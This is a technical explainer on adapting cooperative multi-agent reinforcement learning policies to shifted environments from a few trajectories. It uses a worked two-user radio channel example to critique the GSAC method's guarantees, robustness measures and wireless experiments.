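# Adapting multi-agent reinforcement learning policies to shifted environments from a few trajectories: how it is tested and what robustness under shift means

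## The problem: several training environments, one new one, and little data from it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each time step, the agent receives an observation showing all or part of the environment's state and picks an action. The state then changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. A trajectory is the record of states, actions and rewards from one run, and the return is the total reward in that run, usually with later rewards counting for less.

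Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into the same environment. In the cooperative case, they share one reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines a solution to this case as a joint policy, made up of one local policy per agent. Each local policy chooses actions based only on what its agent has observed and done so far. The number of possible joint policies grows very fast. Over ten steps, an agent that sees one of two things at each step and chooses between two actions has 2 to the power 1,023 deterministic policies, and a team of two such agents has the square of that number.

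Most methods deal with this through centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's policy. Once deployed, each agent has only its own observations. This suits teams that cannot rely on fast communication, but the agents may have to learn separately whatever the team still needs to find out after deployment.

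Trained policies tend to fit the environment that produced them. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two standard algorithms on a simulated combat game under several combinations of enemy strategy and starting conditions. Even with this varied training, the teams won only about 20% of battles under new combinations, compared with about 60% under the ones they had trained on. Few-trajectory adaptation aims to recover the lost performance using a handful of recorded runs from the new environment.

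### Two users and one channel

This invented example is small enough to solve by hand. Two users share a radio channel. In each time slot, each user receives a packet with probability p, independently of the other, and the packet expires at the end of the slot. Each user knows whether it has a packet but not whether the other does. If exactly one user sends, the packet gets through and the team earns a reward of 1. If both send, the packets collide and are lost.

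Under the joint policy "both send", each user transmits whenever it has a packet. A delivery happens when exactly one user has a packet, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Under "one sends", user 1 transmits whenever it has a packet and user 2 stays silent, which delivers an average of p packets per slot. Taking turns would also deliver p, and would be fairer. "Both send" delivers more than "one sends" when 2p(1 − p) > p, which holds when p is below 0.5.

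Having user 2 send its packets only some of the time does not improve on the two joint policies. If it sends them a fraction a of the time, deliveries per slot become p + a·p(1 − 2p), which is linear in a, so the best a is always 0 or 1. The same argument applies to user 1, and past slots carry no information about the next one. For any known p, then, one of the two joint policies is the best possible under decentralised execution, where the users can't see each other's packets. If they could, they would deliver 1 − (1 − p)² per slot, which at p = 0.8 is 0.96 instead of 0.80.

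| Packet probability p | Both send | One sends | Better policy for each p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean of the three | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Lowest of the three | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The example resembles several published problems. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) traces the shared-channel problem to Ooi and Wornell in 1996, and a two-agent version with partial observation to Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein in 2004. In the standard form, which *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) describes, each user has a buffer for one message, and the refill probabilities are 0.9 for one user and 0.1 for the other. An undelivered message stays in the buffer, so memory becomes useful and the simple formulas no longer apply. *Reinforcement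 Learning in Decentralized Stochastic Control Systems with Partial History Sharing* (2020) poses a version in which the users do not know the arrival probabilities and must learn to cope with them. The example is closest to the wireless test in *Causality Meets Locality* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), where a grid of users with two-slot deadlines compete for several access points. They trained on the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

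### Domains, and the distance between them

Each value of p defines one version of the environment, or domain. A team trains in its source domains, and its designers keep the target domain out of training. The domain factor is the number or short vector that distinguishes one domain's dynamics from another's, in this case just p. Liang and colleagues, whose GSAC method estimates the factor from a few target trajectories, assume that the equations governing the system are the same in every domain and that only the factor changes. This strong assumption reduces adapting to a new environment to estimating a few unknown numbers, which is why a handful of trajectories could be enough.

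In the single-agent literature, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls the same idea a "context", which fixes everything about one environment except the available actions. The context may be visible to the agent or hidden, but it must stay constant during a run, so a packet rate that drifts while the users are transmitting is a different problem. The survey also distinguishes interpolation, which is testing inside the range of the training values, from extrapolation, which is testing outside it. For the users on the channel, testing at p = 0.65 is interpolation and testing at p = 0.95 is extrapolation.

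Shift magnitude is the distance from the target to the source domains, on a stated scale. Measured in p, a target of 0.65 is 0.15 from the nearest sources. For teams whose members' abilities change, *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more formal measure, the distance from the new team to the closest training team, with each member weighted by its influence. If rewards and dynamics depend linearly on abilities, the loss from reusing the policy best suited to that closest team is at most a constant times this distance.

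That is an upper bound on the loss, and the actual loss can be much smaller. A large numerical shift may require no adaptation. For example, moving the channel from p = 0.55 to p = 0.95 leaves the best joint policy unchanged. A shift a quarter of that size, from 0.45 to 0.55, does change the best policy, but a team that fails to notice loses only about 0.055 deliveries per slot because the new value is so close to the threshold.

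Even when a parameter does matter, a test that varies it may not test whether agents can infer it. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, studied a single agent on a grid with a hidden wind and measured how much knowing the wind would improve a prediction of the agent's next position. Averaged over all interior positions, with every wind equally likely, the gain was 0.871 on their information measure. At the positions the agent visited, it was 0.077. Part of the drop came from walls, which block the drift, but most came from the wind having already carried the agent downwind, so that its position already revealed the wind. Their agent moved at random and they measured prediction, not return, so the result does not show how a trained policy would perform. It does mean that a method for inferring hidden parameters can look useless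 because the benchmark has little left to infer.

### Shifts that no parameter describes

A team can also meet different opponents, different partners, or a different number of teammates. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) separates changes in task and dynamics from changes in team size and roles, and treats unfamiliar partners as a third category. The channel example shows why the distinction matters. Two training runs might both arrive at "one sends", but with user 1 as the sender in one run and user 2 in the other. If the silent users from the two runs are paired, they deliver nothing at any p. The packet rate has not changed, and even a perfect estimate of it would not help.

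Changing the team size has yet another effect. On a channel with more users, letting a k-th user send raises deliveries only if p is below 1/k. At p = 0.4, two users should both send, but if a third joins, "everyone sends" becomes a mistake, with 0.43 deliveries per slot against 0.48 if the third user doesn't send.

The boundaries of the problem depend partly on whether one counts other players as part of the environment. Kirk and colleagues point out that one can always include them in the environment's dynamics, but their survey leaves such work out because the methods for coping with other players tend to be quite different. Kim and colleagues do include opponents, which they can do because those opponents react to the state of the battle without learning. They leave opponents that learn, and teammates from outside the jointly trained team, to other lines of work. Jing, Li and colleagues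 (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, likewise treat a partner with a fixed policy as part of one agent's environment. Their benchmark, built on a cooperative cooking game, still has separate tracks for unseen partners in familiar kitchens and for new kitchens, because a single score would mix up skill at cooking with fit to a particular partner.

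This distinction matters when adapting from a few runs, because every slot gives evidence about the packet rate, a single number, whatever the users do, while a run shows only the parts of a partner's policy that the team's own behaviour happened to trigger. Success with shifts like a new packet rate is therefore weak evidence about how well a method will adapt to new partners.

### What the team may do in the target

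Two results for the same target environment can mean very different things if only one team was allowed to retrain there. Hu and colleagues sort tests into levels by what they permit.

Zero-shot reuse allows no data from the target environment and no change to the policy's weights, the learned numbers inside it. User 2 enters the environment with p = 0.65 and acts as it was trained to. Kirk and colleagues do allow a policy with memory to adjust during the evaluated run, so a user that counts its packets and changes its behavior halfway through still qualifies.

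The next level is context conditioning, in which the weights stay fixed but the policy receives information about the target environment as an extra input. In GSAC, for example, the agents collect a few trajectories, estimate the domain factor from them, and give the estimate to the trained policy. A team can also feed its recent history directly to the policy, without estimating the domain factor. *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) describes teams that adapt this way over a limited number of episodes.

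Fine-tuning changes the weights by training further on target data. On the channel, it might slightly adjust a, the share of packets that user 2 sends, in whichever direction raises deliveries. The slope of deliveries with respect to a is p(1 − 2p), which is −0.48 at p = 0.8, −0.195 at p = 0.65 and zero at p = 0.5. Close to the threshold, a fine-tuned team therefore learns slowly from noisy runs, although it also has less to gain.

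Full retraining trains a new policy from scratch in the target environment. Hu and colleagues treat it as a boundary case that is useful for comparison but does not show that the original policy was adaptable.

A policy's inputs limit how it can use target data. A multi-task policy trains on all the source domains together, usually with a label identifying the current domain. If the labels are "domain 1", "domain 2" and "domain 3", none of them covers p = 0.65, whereas a policy that takes p itself as input at least receives a meaningful number. Liang and colleagues distinguish multi-task learning from meta-learning by purpose. Multi-task learning aims for high average performance over the source domains, with no guarantee of quick adaptation to a new one, while meta-learning trains a policy to adapt from a few trajectories.

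### What "robust" can mean

Hu and colleagues complain that papers often call a method robust without specifying what the disturbance affects, such as observations, partners, rewards or dynamics. Even when this is specified and only p varies, "robust" can refer to different policies.

Average-case robustness is a high mean return over a distribution of domains. Liang and colleagues optimise this mean, and Mahajan and colleagues do the same over variations of the team. If the three packet rates are equally likely, "one sends" is the more robust policy in this sense, with 0.50 deliveries per slot against 0.38. The ranking depends on the weights, and "both send" would overtake it if p = 0.2 came up more than four times as often as p = 0.8.

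Worst-case robustness is a high return in the least favourable domain of a stated set. By this measure "both send" beats "one sends", 0.32 to 0.20. No policy that can't see the other user's packets can beat 0.32 over this set, because none does better at p = 0.2. Kirk and colleagues use "robust reinforcement learning" for work that optimises the worst case, so for some readers this is the only meaning of robustness. The worst case depends on the choice of set as heavily as the average depends on the weights. If p = 0.2 is removed, "one sends" also has the higher worst-case return, 0.50 to 0.32.

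A team that learns p and chooses accordingly gets a mean of 0.54 and a worst case of 0.32, at least as good as either fixed policy on both measures. But its mean is only 0.04 higher than that of "one sends", and the whole difference comes from p = 0.2. An experiment that reported only average return could easily miss the benefit of adapting, or fail to distinguish it from variation between training runs.

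Raw returns also don't distinguish a bad policy from a bad domain. At p = 0.2, few packets get through because few arrive to be sent. Retained performance corrects for this by dividing the return in the target by the best return achievable there. "Both send" retains 100% at p = 0.2 and 40% at p = 0.8, while "one sends" retains 62.5% and 100%. "One sends" is therefore the safer policy by lowest retained performance, whereas "both send" is safer by lowest raw return.

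A more common measure is the generalisation gap, the return in training minus the return in testing. Kirk and colleagues warn that a policy acting at random can have a gap of zero. The channel example shows a less obvious failure. A team that learned "both send" at p = 0.2 and moves to p = 0.8 delivers 0.32 in both settings, so its gap is zero even though it delivers 60% less than it could at p = 0.8. Retained performance reveals this loss, but calculating it requires knowing what a strong policy would achieve in the target domain. For the channel, a formula gives that value. In a larger system, it has to come from training a strong policy in the target domain itself, with the same limits on what each agent can observe. If that training falls short, the ratio overstates how well every method does.

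Speed of recovery is how much target data a team needs before its return reaches a stated share of the best achievable. Suppose the users start with "both send", know that they should switch when p exceeds 0.5, and play a run of ten slots. If they pool their records, they have 20 observations of whether a packet arrived. At p = 0.8 that is nearly always enough, and the team goes from 40% to 100% of the best achievable return after one run. At p = 0.65 there is a 5% chance that fewer than half of the observations show an arrival, which would lead the users to choose the wrong policy, and a further 7% chance of an exact tie. Five runs bring the combined risk well below 1%. If user 2 has to decide from its own ten slots alone, the chance of choosing the wrong policy after one run rises to 9%, and the chance of a tie to 15%.

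## What the mathematical guarantees promise

Liang and colleagues prove a result about each stage of GSAC (Generalizable and Scalable Actor-Critic), from learning how the environment works to acting in a new one. In their setting, each agent (a radio user or a stretch of road, for example) is a node in a network, and its next state depends only on its own action, its own current state and its neighbours' current states.

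### How GSAC works

GSAC starts from an equation for each component of an agent's state:

s′ = f(b ⊙ s, c ⊙ a, d ⊙ ω, u)

Here s′ is the component's next value, s lists the current states of the agent and its neighbours, a is the agent's action, ω is its domain factor and u is random noise. The masks b, c and d are lists of zeros and ones. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so a zero in a mask removes a variable that has no effect on this component. Only ω differs between domains.

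This model comes from single-agent work. In *AdaRL*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) wrote the environment's dynamics in this form, with similar equations for observations and rewards, and trained a policy that takes the factor as an input. To adapt, their agent estimates the factor from a few samples and needs no further training. One of their examples is the video game Pong with the screen rotated and covered in noise. The agent has to know the rotation, but it can ignore the noise level, which does not change the best policy. Huang and colleagues credit earlier methods with the similar idea that an agent in a new environment may need to update only a few parameters. Liang and colleagues extend the model to networks of agents and bound the data that the stages need. Unlike AdaRL, which can handle partly observed environments, GSAC assumes that agents see their local states in full.

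The first job is to recover the masks from runs recorded in the source domains. GSAC tests whether two variables are statistically independent, either outright or after accounting for some set of other variables. If they are, it deletes the link between them. Time gives the direction of the remaining links, because causes come first. The index of the source domain stands in for the unknown factor: if a component behaves differently across domains and no other variable accounts for it, the factor must affect it. The number of time steps this takes is of the order of

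k · q · log(kn/δ) / λ²

where k is the number of state variables in an agent's neighbourhood, q is the largest number of direct causes that any variable has, n is the number of agents, δ is the accepted probability of a mistake, and λ is the strength of the weakest true link. Halving λ quadruples the data. The formula may understate the effect of q. The proof lets the number of joint values of the other variables in a test grow in proportion to q, but for on-off variables that number doubles with each one.

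GSAC then keeps the variables that directly affect each agent's reward, the variables that affect those one step earlier, and so on back for κ steps. In the wireless test, each user's state included a channel-quality reading and a grid position that did not affect deliveries. Dropping them cut the inputs for a neighbourhood of five users from 20 to 10.

The number κ also sets how far away an agent looks. Influence travels at most one link per time step, so an agent more than κ links away cannot affect this agent's reward during the next κ steps. Later rewards count for less because the return multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Qu, Wierman and Li had already shown that ignoring distant agents changes an agent's expected return by at most rγ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ), where r is the largest possible reward. In GSAC, which also drops the irrelevant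 variables, the bound is three times as large.

In each training round, GSAC picks a source domain at random and runs the agents in it, with the estimated factor as an extra input. Each agent has a critic, a table that estimates the future reward for every combination of local state, action and factor. After each step, the agent moves one entry of the table a little towards the reward it has just received plus γ times the entry for the next situation. At the end of the round, each agent adjusts its policy, called the actor, to make actions more likely if the critics of nearby agents estimate a high future reward for them. The goal is a high mean return over the distribution of domains.

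In the target domain, the agents estimate the factor by choosing the one that makes the recorded transitions most likely, then run the trained policy with that estimate.

### The three main results

The bound on the error of the estimated factor ω̂ is

|ω̂ − ω| ≤ C √(D log(nT/δ) / T)

with probability at least 1 − δ. T is the amount of data, D measures the size of the space of possible factors, and C is a constant that grows as domains become harder to tell apart. Apart from the logarithm, the error shrinks as one over the square root of the data.

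The proof in the appendix gives a rate slower than this. It shows that the squared error shrinks like 1/√T, so the error shrinks only like one over the fourth root of T, and halving it would take sixteen times as much data instead of four. The faster rate is standard for well-behaved statistical models and holds for the packet rate in the two-user example, so the result can probably be repaired. The meaning of T also changes, from the number of time steps in a trajectory in this result to the number of trajectories in the adaptation theorem. With ten-step trajectories, that changes the error bound by a factor of about three.

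The result about training concerns the gradient of the mean return J, which measures how much small changes to the policy's parameters could still improve it. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

average of ‖∇J‖² ≤ 1/√K + γ^(κ+1) + 1/√T + 1/√M

where ‖∇J‖ is the length of the gradient, K is the number of training rounds, T is now the data used to estimate each source domain's factor, and M is the number of source domains. The last term is there because the sources are only a sample from the distribution of domains. Suppose the packet rates for the two users come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. With M = 3, there is a one in four chance that all three rates fall on the same side of 0.5, and the team then never trains in a domain where the other joint policy is better. With M = 10 the chance is 0.2%.

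A small gradient does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose p = 0.8 and each user sends 62.5% of its packets. Neither user can raise deliveries by changing its own share, so the gradient is zero, but the team delivers 0.50 packets per slot instead of 0.80. Two users that start with the same share and follow the exact gradient reach this point. Random variation in training would usually push them away from it, but the bound does not rule out this outcome.

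Theorem 4 is the adaptation guarantee:

E[return in the target, using ω̂] ≥ J − ΛC √(log(n/δ) / T)

The left side is an average over target domains. J is the mean return over the same distribution of domains when the trained policy receives the true factor. Λ limits how fast the return can fall as the estimated factor moves away from the true one. T is the number of target trajectories.

### What Theorem 4 compares

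Theorem 4 limits how much return a policy loses by having to estimate the factor instead of knowing it. Its benchmark is the trained policy's mean return, not the best return available in the target. Suppose training produced "both send" and the policy ignored its estimate of p. Its mean over the three packet rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.38 deliveries per slot. Since a wrong estimate changes nothing, Λ is zero and the theorem holds exactly, even though the policy never adapts. The theorem would also hold for a team that never sends.

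The training result bounds the gradient, not the distance from the best return, so it does not fill this gap. Even together, the two results do not imply high retained performance.

Theorem 4 is also about average-case robustness. It assumes that the target comes from the same distribution as the sources, and it averages over the possible targets. "One sends" delivers 0.50 on average over the three packet rates but only 0.20 at p = 0.2, which is consistent with the guarantee. A policy could do much worse on a rare target without noticeably changing the mean.

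The wireless experiment does not quite match these conditions. Liang and colleagues fixed the main target at 0.65. If the distribution contains only the three source rates, 0.65 can never be drawn. If it is uniform between 0 and 1, 0.65 can be drawn, but the theorem covers the average over all draws, not 0.65 in particular.

For any given target, the proof shows that the policy does almost as well with the estimated factor as with the true one, provided the estimate is good and the return is smooth. This is useful if the policy performs well when given the true value. But a policy trained on factor values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 may perform badly at 0.95 even if the estimate is perfect.

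### The convergence bound with three source domains

The experiments used M = 3 and γ = 0.95, and the appendix gives enough of the constants to gauge the size of the training bound at those values. That bound can be compared with a limit that holds for any policy, even before training. Liang and colleagues show that ‖∇J‖ never exceeds rL/(1 − γ)², where L limits how sensitive the policy's log-probabilities are to its parameters. At γ = 0.95, ‖∇J‖² therefore cannot exceed 160,000 r²L².

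The part of the bound that comes from ignoring distant agents is

12r²L²γ^(κ+1) / (1 − γ)⁶

With κ = 1, so that each agent looks only at its immediate neighbours, this is about 4,300 times the limit that holds without training. More training rounds, data or source domains would not reduce it. It falls below that limit only when κ reaches 165, but every user in a five-by-five grid is within a few links of every other. Setting κ high enough to cover the whole grid would remove the error entirely, but the method scales because agents ignore those farther away, and they would no longer do so.

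Even without that term, three source domains are too few for the bound to be informative. The published term for M is

B(rL + G)d √(log(4M/δ) / M) / (1 − γ)²

where d is the number of policy parameters, G limits how fast the gradient changes with them, and B is an unspecified constant. This term has lost a factor of rL/(1 − γ)² between two lines of the proof. The units confirm the slip: doubling every reward should quadruple a squared gradient, but it only doubles this term.

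With the factor restored, the term is at least Bd√(log(4M/δ)/M) times the limit that holds without training. At M = 3 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 1.35. If B is 1 and the policy has only 100 parameters, the term is at least 135 times that limit, and M would have to exceed 160,000 to bring it below the limit. The value of B is a guess, but it would have to be tiny to change the conclusion.

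So at M = 3 and γ = 0.95, the bound is too loose to show whether training achieved anything. Worst-case bounds in reinforcement learning often have very large constants, but this one still shows which quantities reduce the error and roughly how fast. The theorem also does not cover the experiments, because it requires step sizes that shrink over time and the experiments used constant ones for the actor and the critic.

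### Estimating the packet rate

In the two-user example, suppose the target is p = 0.65 and the team estimates p by the share of observed slots in which a packet arrived. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N) for N observed slots, or about 0.15 for ten slots and 0.034 for 200. GSAC's wireless experiments use 20 trajectories of ten steps each, which gives 200 time steps per domain.

The users need only know whether p is above 0.5. If they wrongly conclude it is below 0.5, both of them send, and they deliver 0.455 packets per slot instead of 0.65. The mistake reduces deliveries by 0.195 per slot, or 30% of the best achievable return. The table assumes they toss a coin if exactly half of the slots had an arrival.

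| Observed slots | Standard error | Chance of the wrong policy | Average loss per slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.151 | 17% | 0.033 |
| 50 | 0.067 | 1.5% | 0.003 |
| 200 | 0.034 | less than 0.001% | less than 0.00001 |

With ten slots of data, the threshold of 0.5 is only one standard error away, but the average loss is still about 5% of the best return. As data is added, this loss falls much faster than the standard error, because an error matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of 0.5. A target of 0.52 would need far more data to classify reliably, but misclassifying it would reduce the return by only about 0.02 deliveries per slot.

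A formal guarantee is weaker because it has to account for unlucky samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent observations, puts the estimate within 0.43 of the truth with 95% confidence after ten slots and within 0.10 after 200. Only the 200-slot bound is tight enough to show that p = 0.65 is above the threshold. A few trajectories can therefore be enough in practice, even when a guarantee would require more.

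The example favours the method because it has a single unknown number, every slot provides evidence about it, and the arrivals are independent. The same number of slots would reveal less if there were several unknown factors, or if the effects showed up only in rare states.

### What breaks when an assumption fails

Liang and colleagues point out that GSAC can still run when its assumptions do not hold, and that only the guarantees no longer apply. How much this matters depends on which assumption fails.

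Faithfulness means that variables look independent in the data only when the causal structure makes them so, which rules out effects that happen to cancel. The two-user channel can violate it. Suppose both users send every packet in data recorded at p = 0.5. A delivery happens when exactly one of them has a packet, so the probability of a delivery is 0.5 whether or not user 1 has a packet. Adding equal amounts of data from p = 0.2 and p = 0.8 doesn't help, because the probability becomes 0.38 in both cases. The independence test would delete the link between user 1's packet and the delivery, and the later stages could then discard a variable that matters. Varying the behaviour fixes this case. If each user sends only half of its packets, the probability of a delivery at p = 0.5 is 0.50 when user 1 has a packet and 0.25 when it doesn't.

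The theorems also require smoothness in the factor, meaning that a small change in ω causes only a proportionally small change in the dynamics, the expected returns and the gradient. Liang and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for physical quantities such as traffic loads. Theorem 4 also needs the return to change smoothly with the estimate the policy receives while the true factor stays fixed, but their list of assumptions omits this. The best policy for the channel doesn't meet this second condition. At p = 0.65, moving the estimate from 0.51 to 0.49 cuts deliveries from 0.65 to 0.455, so no finite Λ exists.

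A softer rule restores the guarantee. Suppose user 2's share of packets sent falls steadily from 1 when the estimate is 0.4 to 0 when it is 0.6. At p = 0.65, Λ is about 0.98, and an error of 0.15 can reduce deliveries by at most about 0.15 per slot. However, the policy is slightly wrong near the threshold even with a perfect estimate, and at p = 0.55 it loses about 0.014 deliveries per slot.

The estimation step requires domains to be distinguishable, meaning that two different factors must lead to distributions over next states that differ in proportion to the difference between the factors. If the distributions barely differ, C becomes very large and the estimate is unreliable. This is harmless if the same policy is best for both factors, but it is a problem if the difference shows only under actions that the team didn't take while recording. Suppose the new domain changes how reliably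 user 2's transmissions get through. If the team records its trajectories while using "one sends", user 2 never transmits, and the data don't show whether it would now be the better sender.

The assumption that the causal structure stays the same is the hardest to check from a few trajectories. Huang and colleagues let a link exist in only some domains, because the factor can switch it off in the others. But the masks must already contain the link, so the model cannot represent one that first appears in the target. Suppose that in the target the users' packets always arrive together, still with p = 0.2 for each user. The team can estimate p perfectly, choose "both send" and deliver nothing, because every packet collides, while "one sends" would have delivered 0.20. More data would only make the team more confident in the wrong policy, unless it also checked whether the model fitted the new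 trajectories.

### Bounds for a particular target

Some other bounds do compare a policy with the best one for a given target. For a single agent, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, bound the regret, the difference between the best return achievable in the target and what the adapted policy gets. Their policy receives a summary of recent history from an encoder instead of an explicit estimate of the parameters. One term of the bound is

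2γrΔ / (1 − γ)²

where Δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the source's and the target's distributions over next states. They measure it by total variation distance, the most that the probabilities of any event can differ. Further terms cover imperfect training and differences in how the agent behaves in the two domains.

This bound has the form that Theorem 4 lacks, because it compares against the target's own best policy and weakens as the target gets more distant. However, the numbers are again too large to use directly. At γ = 0.95 the term is 760rΔ, and no return can exceed 20r, so the bound becomes uninformative once Δ passes about 0.026. Moving one user's packet rate from 0.8 to 0.65 gives a Δ of 0.15. The bound also loosens for changes that require no adaptation, such as the move from p = 0.55 to p = 0.95. Xu and colleagues use the bound to argue that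 designers should limit how sharply the encoder's summary changes when the recent history changes slightly, and they do not intend all of it to be tight.

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, make explicit a requirement that any transfer from source to target has to face. Every transition that is possible in the target must also be possible in the source:

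if P_target(s′ | s, a) > 0, then P_source(s′ | s, a) > 0

Without this support condition, the best policy for the target might depend on events that never occur in the source, so the agent could not practise for them. The source may include events that never occur in the target, as when a robot trains with all its joints working for a target in which one is broken. For the two users, any source rate strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition for every target rate, since each user sometimes has a packet and sometimes doesn't. The condition would fail if the target could also deliver two packets to a user in one slot and no source ever did.

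Their method keeps training in the source but adds a correction to the reward: the logarithm of a transition's probability in the target minus the logarithm of its probability in the source. This penalises the agent for relying on events that are less likely in the target. Two classifiers, trained to tell source transitions from target transitions, estimate the correction. The resulting policy performs nearly as well in the target as the best policy there, if that best policy would earn a similar return in the source. The guaranteed bound on the shortfall is at least twice the difference between the best policy's returns in the two environments. For the two users, "one sends" delivers 0.80 in a source with p = 0.8 and 0.65 in the target, so the bound would be at least 0.30 per slot, although reusing the policy actually loses nothing.

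Eysenbach and colleagues note that most work on meta-reinforcement learning assumes that the source tasks come from the same distribution as the target task. Their method does not make this assumption, as GSAC does, but it trains the agent for one specific target and keeps collecting data from that target during training. The result therefore does not cover a policy that must adapt from a few trajectories with fixed weights.

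For teams whose members' abilities change, Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues give a bound that also applies to a particular target team, based on its distance to the closest training team. The usual argument for this kind of bound starts from the assumption that replacing the old team with the new one changes the return of any joint policy by at most x. The new team's best policy then has a return at most x higher with the new team than with the old one, and the reused policy's return is at most x lower. Since the reused policy was the best one for the old team, its return with the new team is at most 2x below that of the new team's best policy.

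In the channel example, a user's ability could be the probability that its transmission gets through when the other user is silent. With p = 0.8 and abilities of 1 for user 1 and 0.8 for user 2, the best joint policy has user 1 send and delivers 0.80. If user 1's ability drops to 0.7, the old policy delivers 0.56, while user 2 would deliver 0.64 by sending instead, so the loss is 0.08. The argument above gives a limit of 0.48 on this loss, twice the 0.24 by which the drop in ability can change the return of any joint policy. If user 2's ability had dropped instead, the old policy would have lost nothing, because user 2 was not sending.

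## Experiments that estimate the changed parameter and redeploy

Liang and colleagues tested GSAC in two simulations, one of a wireless network and one of traffic signals, each with three source domains. The wireless test is better evidence about adaptation because two of its three baselines also train in the source domains, whereas the only baseline in the traffic test learns from scratch.

### The wireless test

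The benchmark comes from *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019), which also introduced Scalable Actor Critic, the algorithm that GSAC extends. Users occupy the cells of a square grid, with access points at the corners. In each time slot, a user receives a new packet with probability p. In GSAC's version, the packet expires after two slots. The user can send its oldest packet to a nearby access point or stay idle. If two users pick the same access point, neither packet gets through. Otherwise, the transmission succeeds with a probability that Liang and colleagues drew at random between 0 and 1. A successful transmission earns the user a reward of 1.

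The experiments used grids of 3×3, 4×4 and 5×5 users. The source rates were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the main target rate was 0.65. Each domain had 20 recorded runs of ten slots.

The three grid sizes are there to show that the method scales, but they are a mild test of this. Two users affect each other directly only if they share an access point, so nobody has more than eight neighbours, and the user at the centre of the 3×3 grid already has eight. The average number of neighbours rises only from 4.4 on the smallest grid to 5.8 on the largest, while the team grows from 9 users to 25. (The conference slides by Liang and colleagues label the grids as having 16, 25 and 36 agents. Those are the numbers of cell corners, so the labels may count access points.)

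The arrival rate is an especially easy parameter to estimate. In Qu and colleagues' model, each arrival appears in the user's queue immediately, whatever anyone transmits, so a user can estimate the rate by counting arrivals. Its recorded runs give it 200 observations. If all users in a domain share one rate and pool their records, a single run on the 5×5 grid gives 250.

### The three rivals

The names of the rivals begin with SAC, for Scalable Actor Critic. This is not the better-known Soft Actor-Critic.

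SAC-MTL is the multi-task policy. Its domain label is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the current domain and zeros elsewhere. The labels for the domains with p = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 might be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), respectively.

SAC-FT also trains on all three sources but receives no input identifying the current one. It learns a single compromise policy, then fine-tunes the weights in the target. SAC-LFS ("learning from scratch") starts in the target with an untrained policy.

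| Method | Extra input to the policy | Trains in the sources | Trains in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAC | Estimated arrival rate | Yes | No |
| SAC-MTL | One-hot domain label | Yes | Unclear |
| SAC-FT | None | Yes | Yes |
| SAC-LFS | None | No | Yes |

### The order of results

Liang and colleagues report that GSAC had the best return over the first 30 episodes in the target. SAC-MTL did moderately well at first and then improved steadily. SAC-FT started poorly. SAC-LFS learned most slowly and had the lowest return overall. Liang and colleagues plot the returns without a table and don't say whether SAC-MTL had caught up with GSAC by the end.

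They explain the ranking by saying that SAC-MTL benefits from structure the domains share but adapts slowly without an explicit factor, and that SAC-FT needs more target data because it has to change its weights. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate either cause.

It is odd that SAC-LFS ranks last, because it trains on the target itself. With enough episodes, it should at least match policies trained elsewhere, unless it gets stuck at a poor solution. Either training stopped before it could catch up, or "overall" includes its slow start. In either case, its return doesn't show the best return achievable in the target, and retained performance can't be calculated without that.

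Comparing GSAC with a simple rule that involves no learning would have made its results easier to judge. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems* (2020) both use this wireless benchmark and compare their learned policies with a version of ALOHA, a protocol in which each user sends its oldest packet with a certain probability. On a 5×5 grid, the learned policy in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems* outperformed ALOHA. The protocol would be an even more natural comparison for GSAC, because users could also estimate p in the target and redeploy, with almost no work, by resetting their sending probability to suit it.

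It is uncertain how reliable this ranking is. In the preprint's checklist, Liang and colleagues say they report no error bars because their computing budget was limited. That answer may predate the final experiments, since the checklist refers to a single benchmark and the paper has two. But the description of the experiments doesn't give the number of seeds either, so readers can't tell how much of a lead might come from a lucky training run. The paper reports no statistical test to support the abstract's claim that GSAC "significantly outperforms" its rivals.

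### A label for a domain nobody labelled

SAC-MTL needs a label in the target environment, but none of its three labels corresponds to p = 0.65. Liang and colleagues say they deploy the policy with a label z′ but do not define it. No single source is nearest to the target, because 0.65 is equally far from 0.5 and 0.8, so the label can't be chosen by distance. A fourth label would connect to weights that were never trained.

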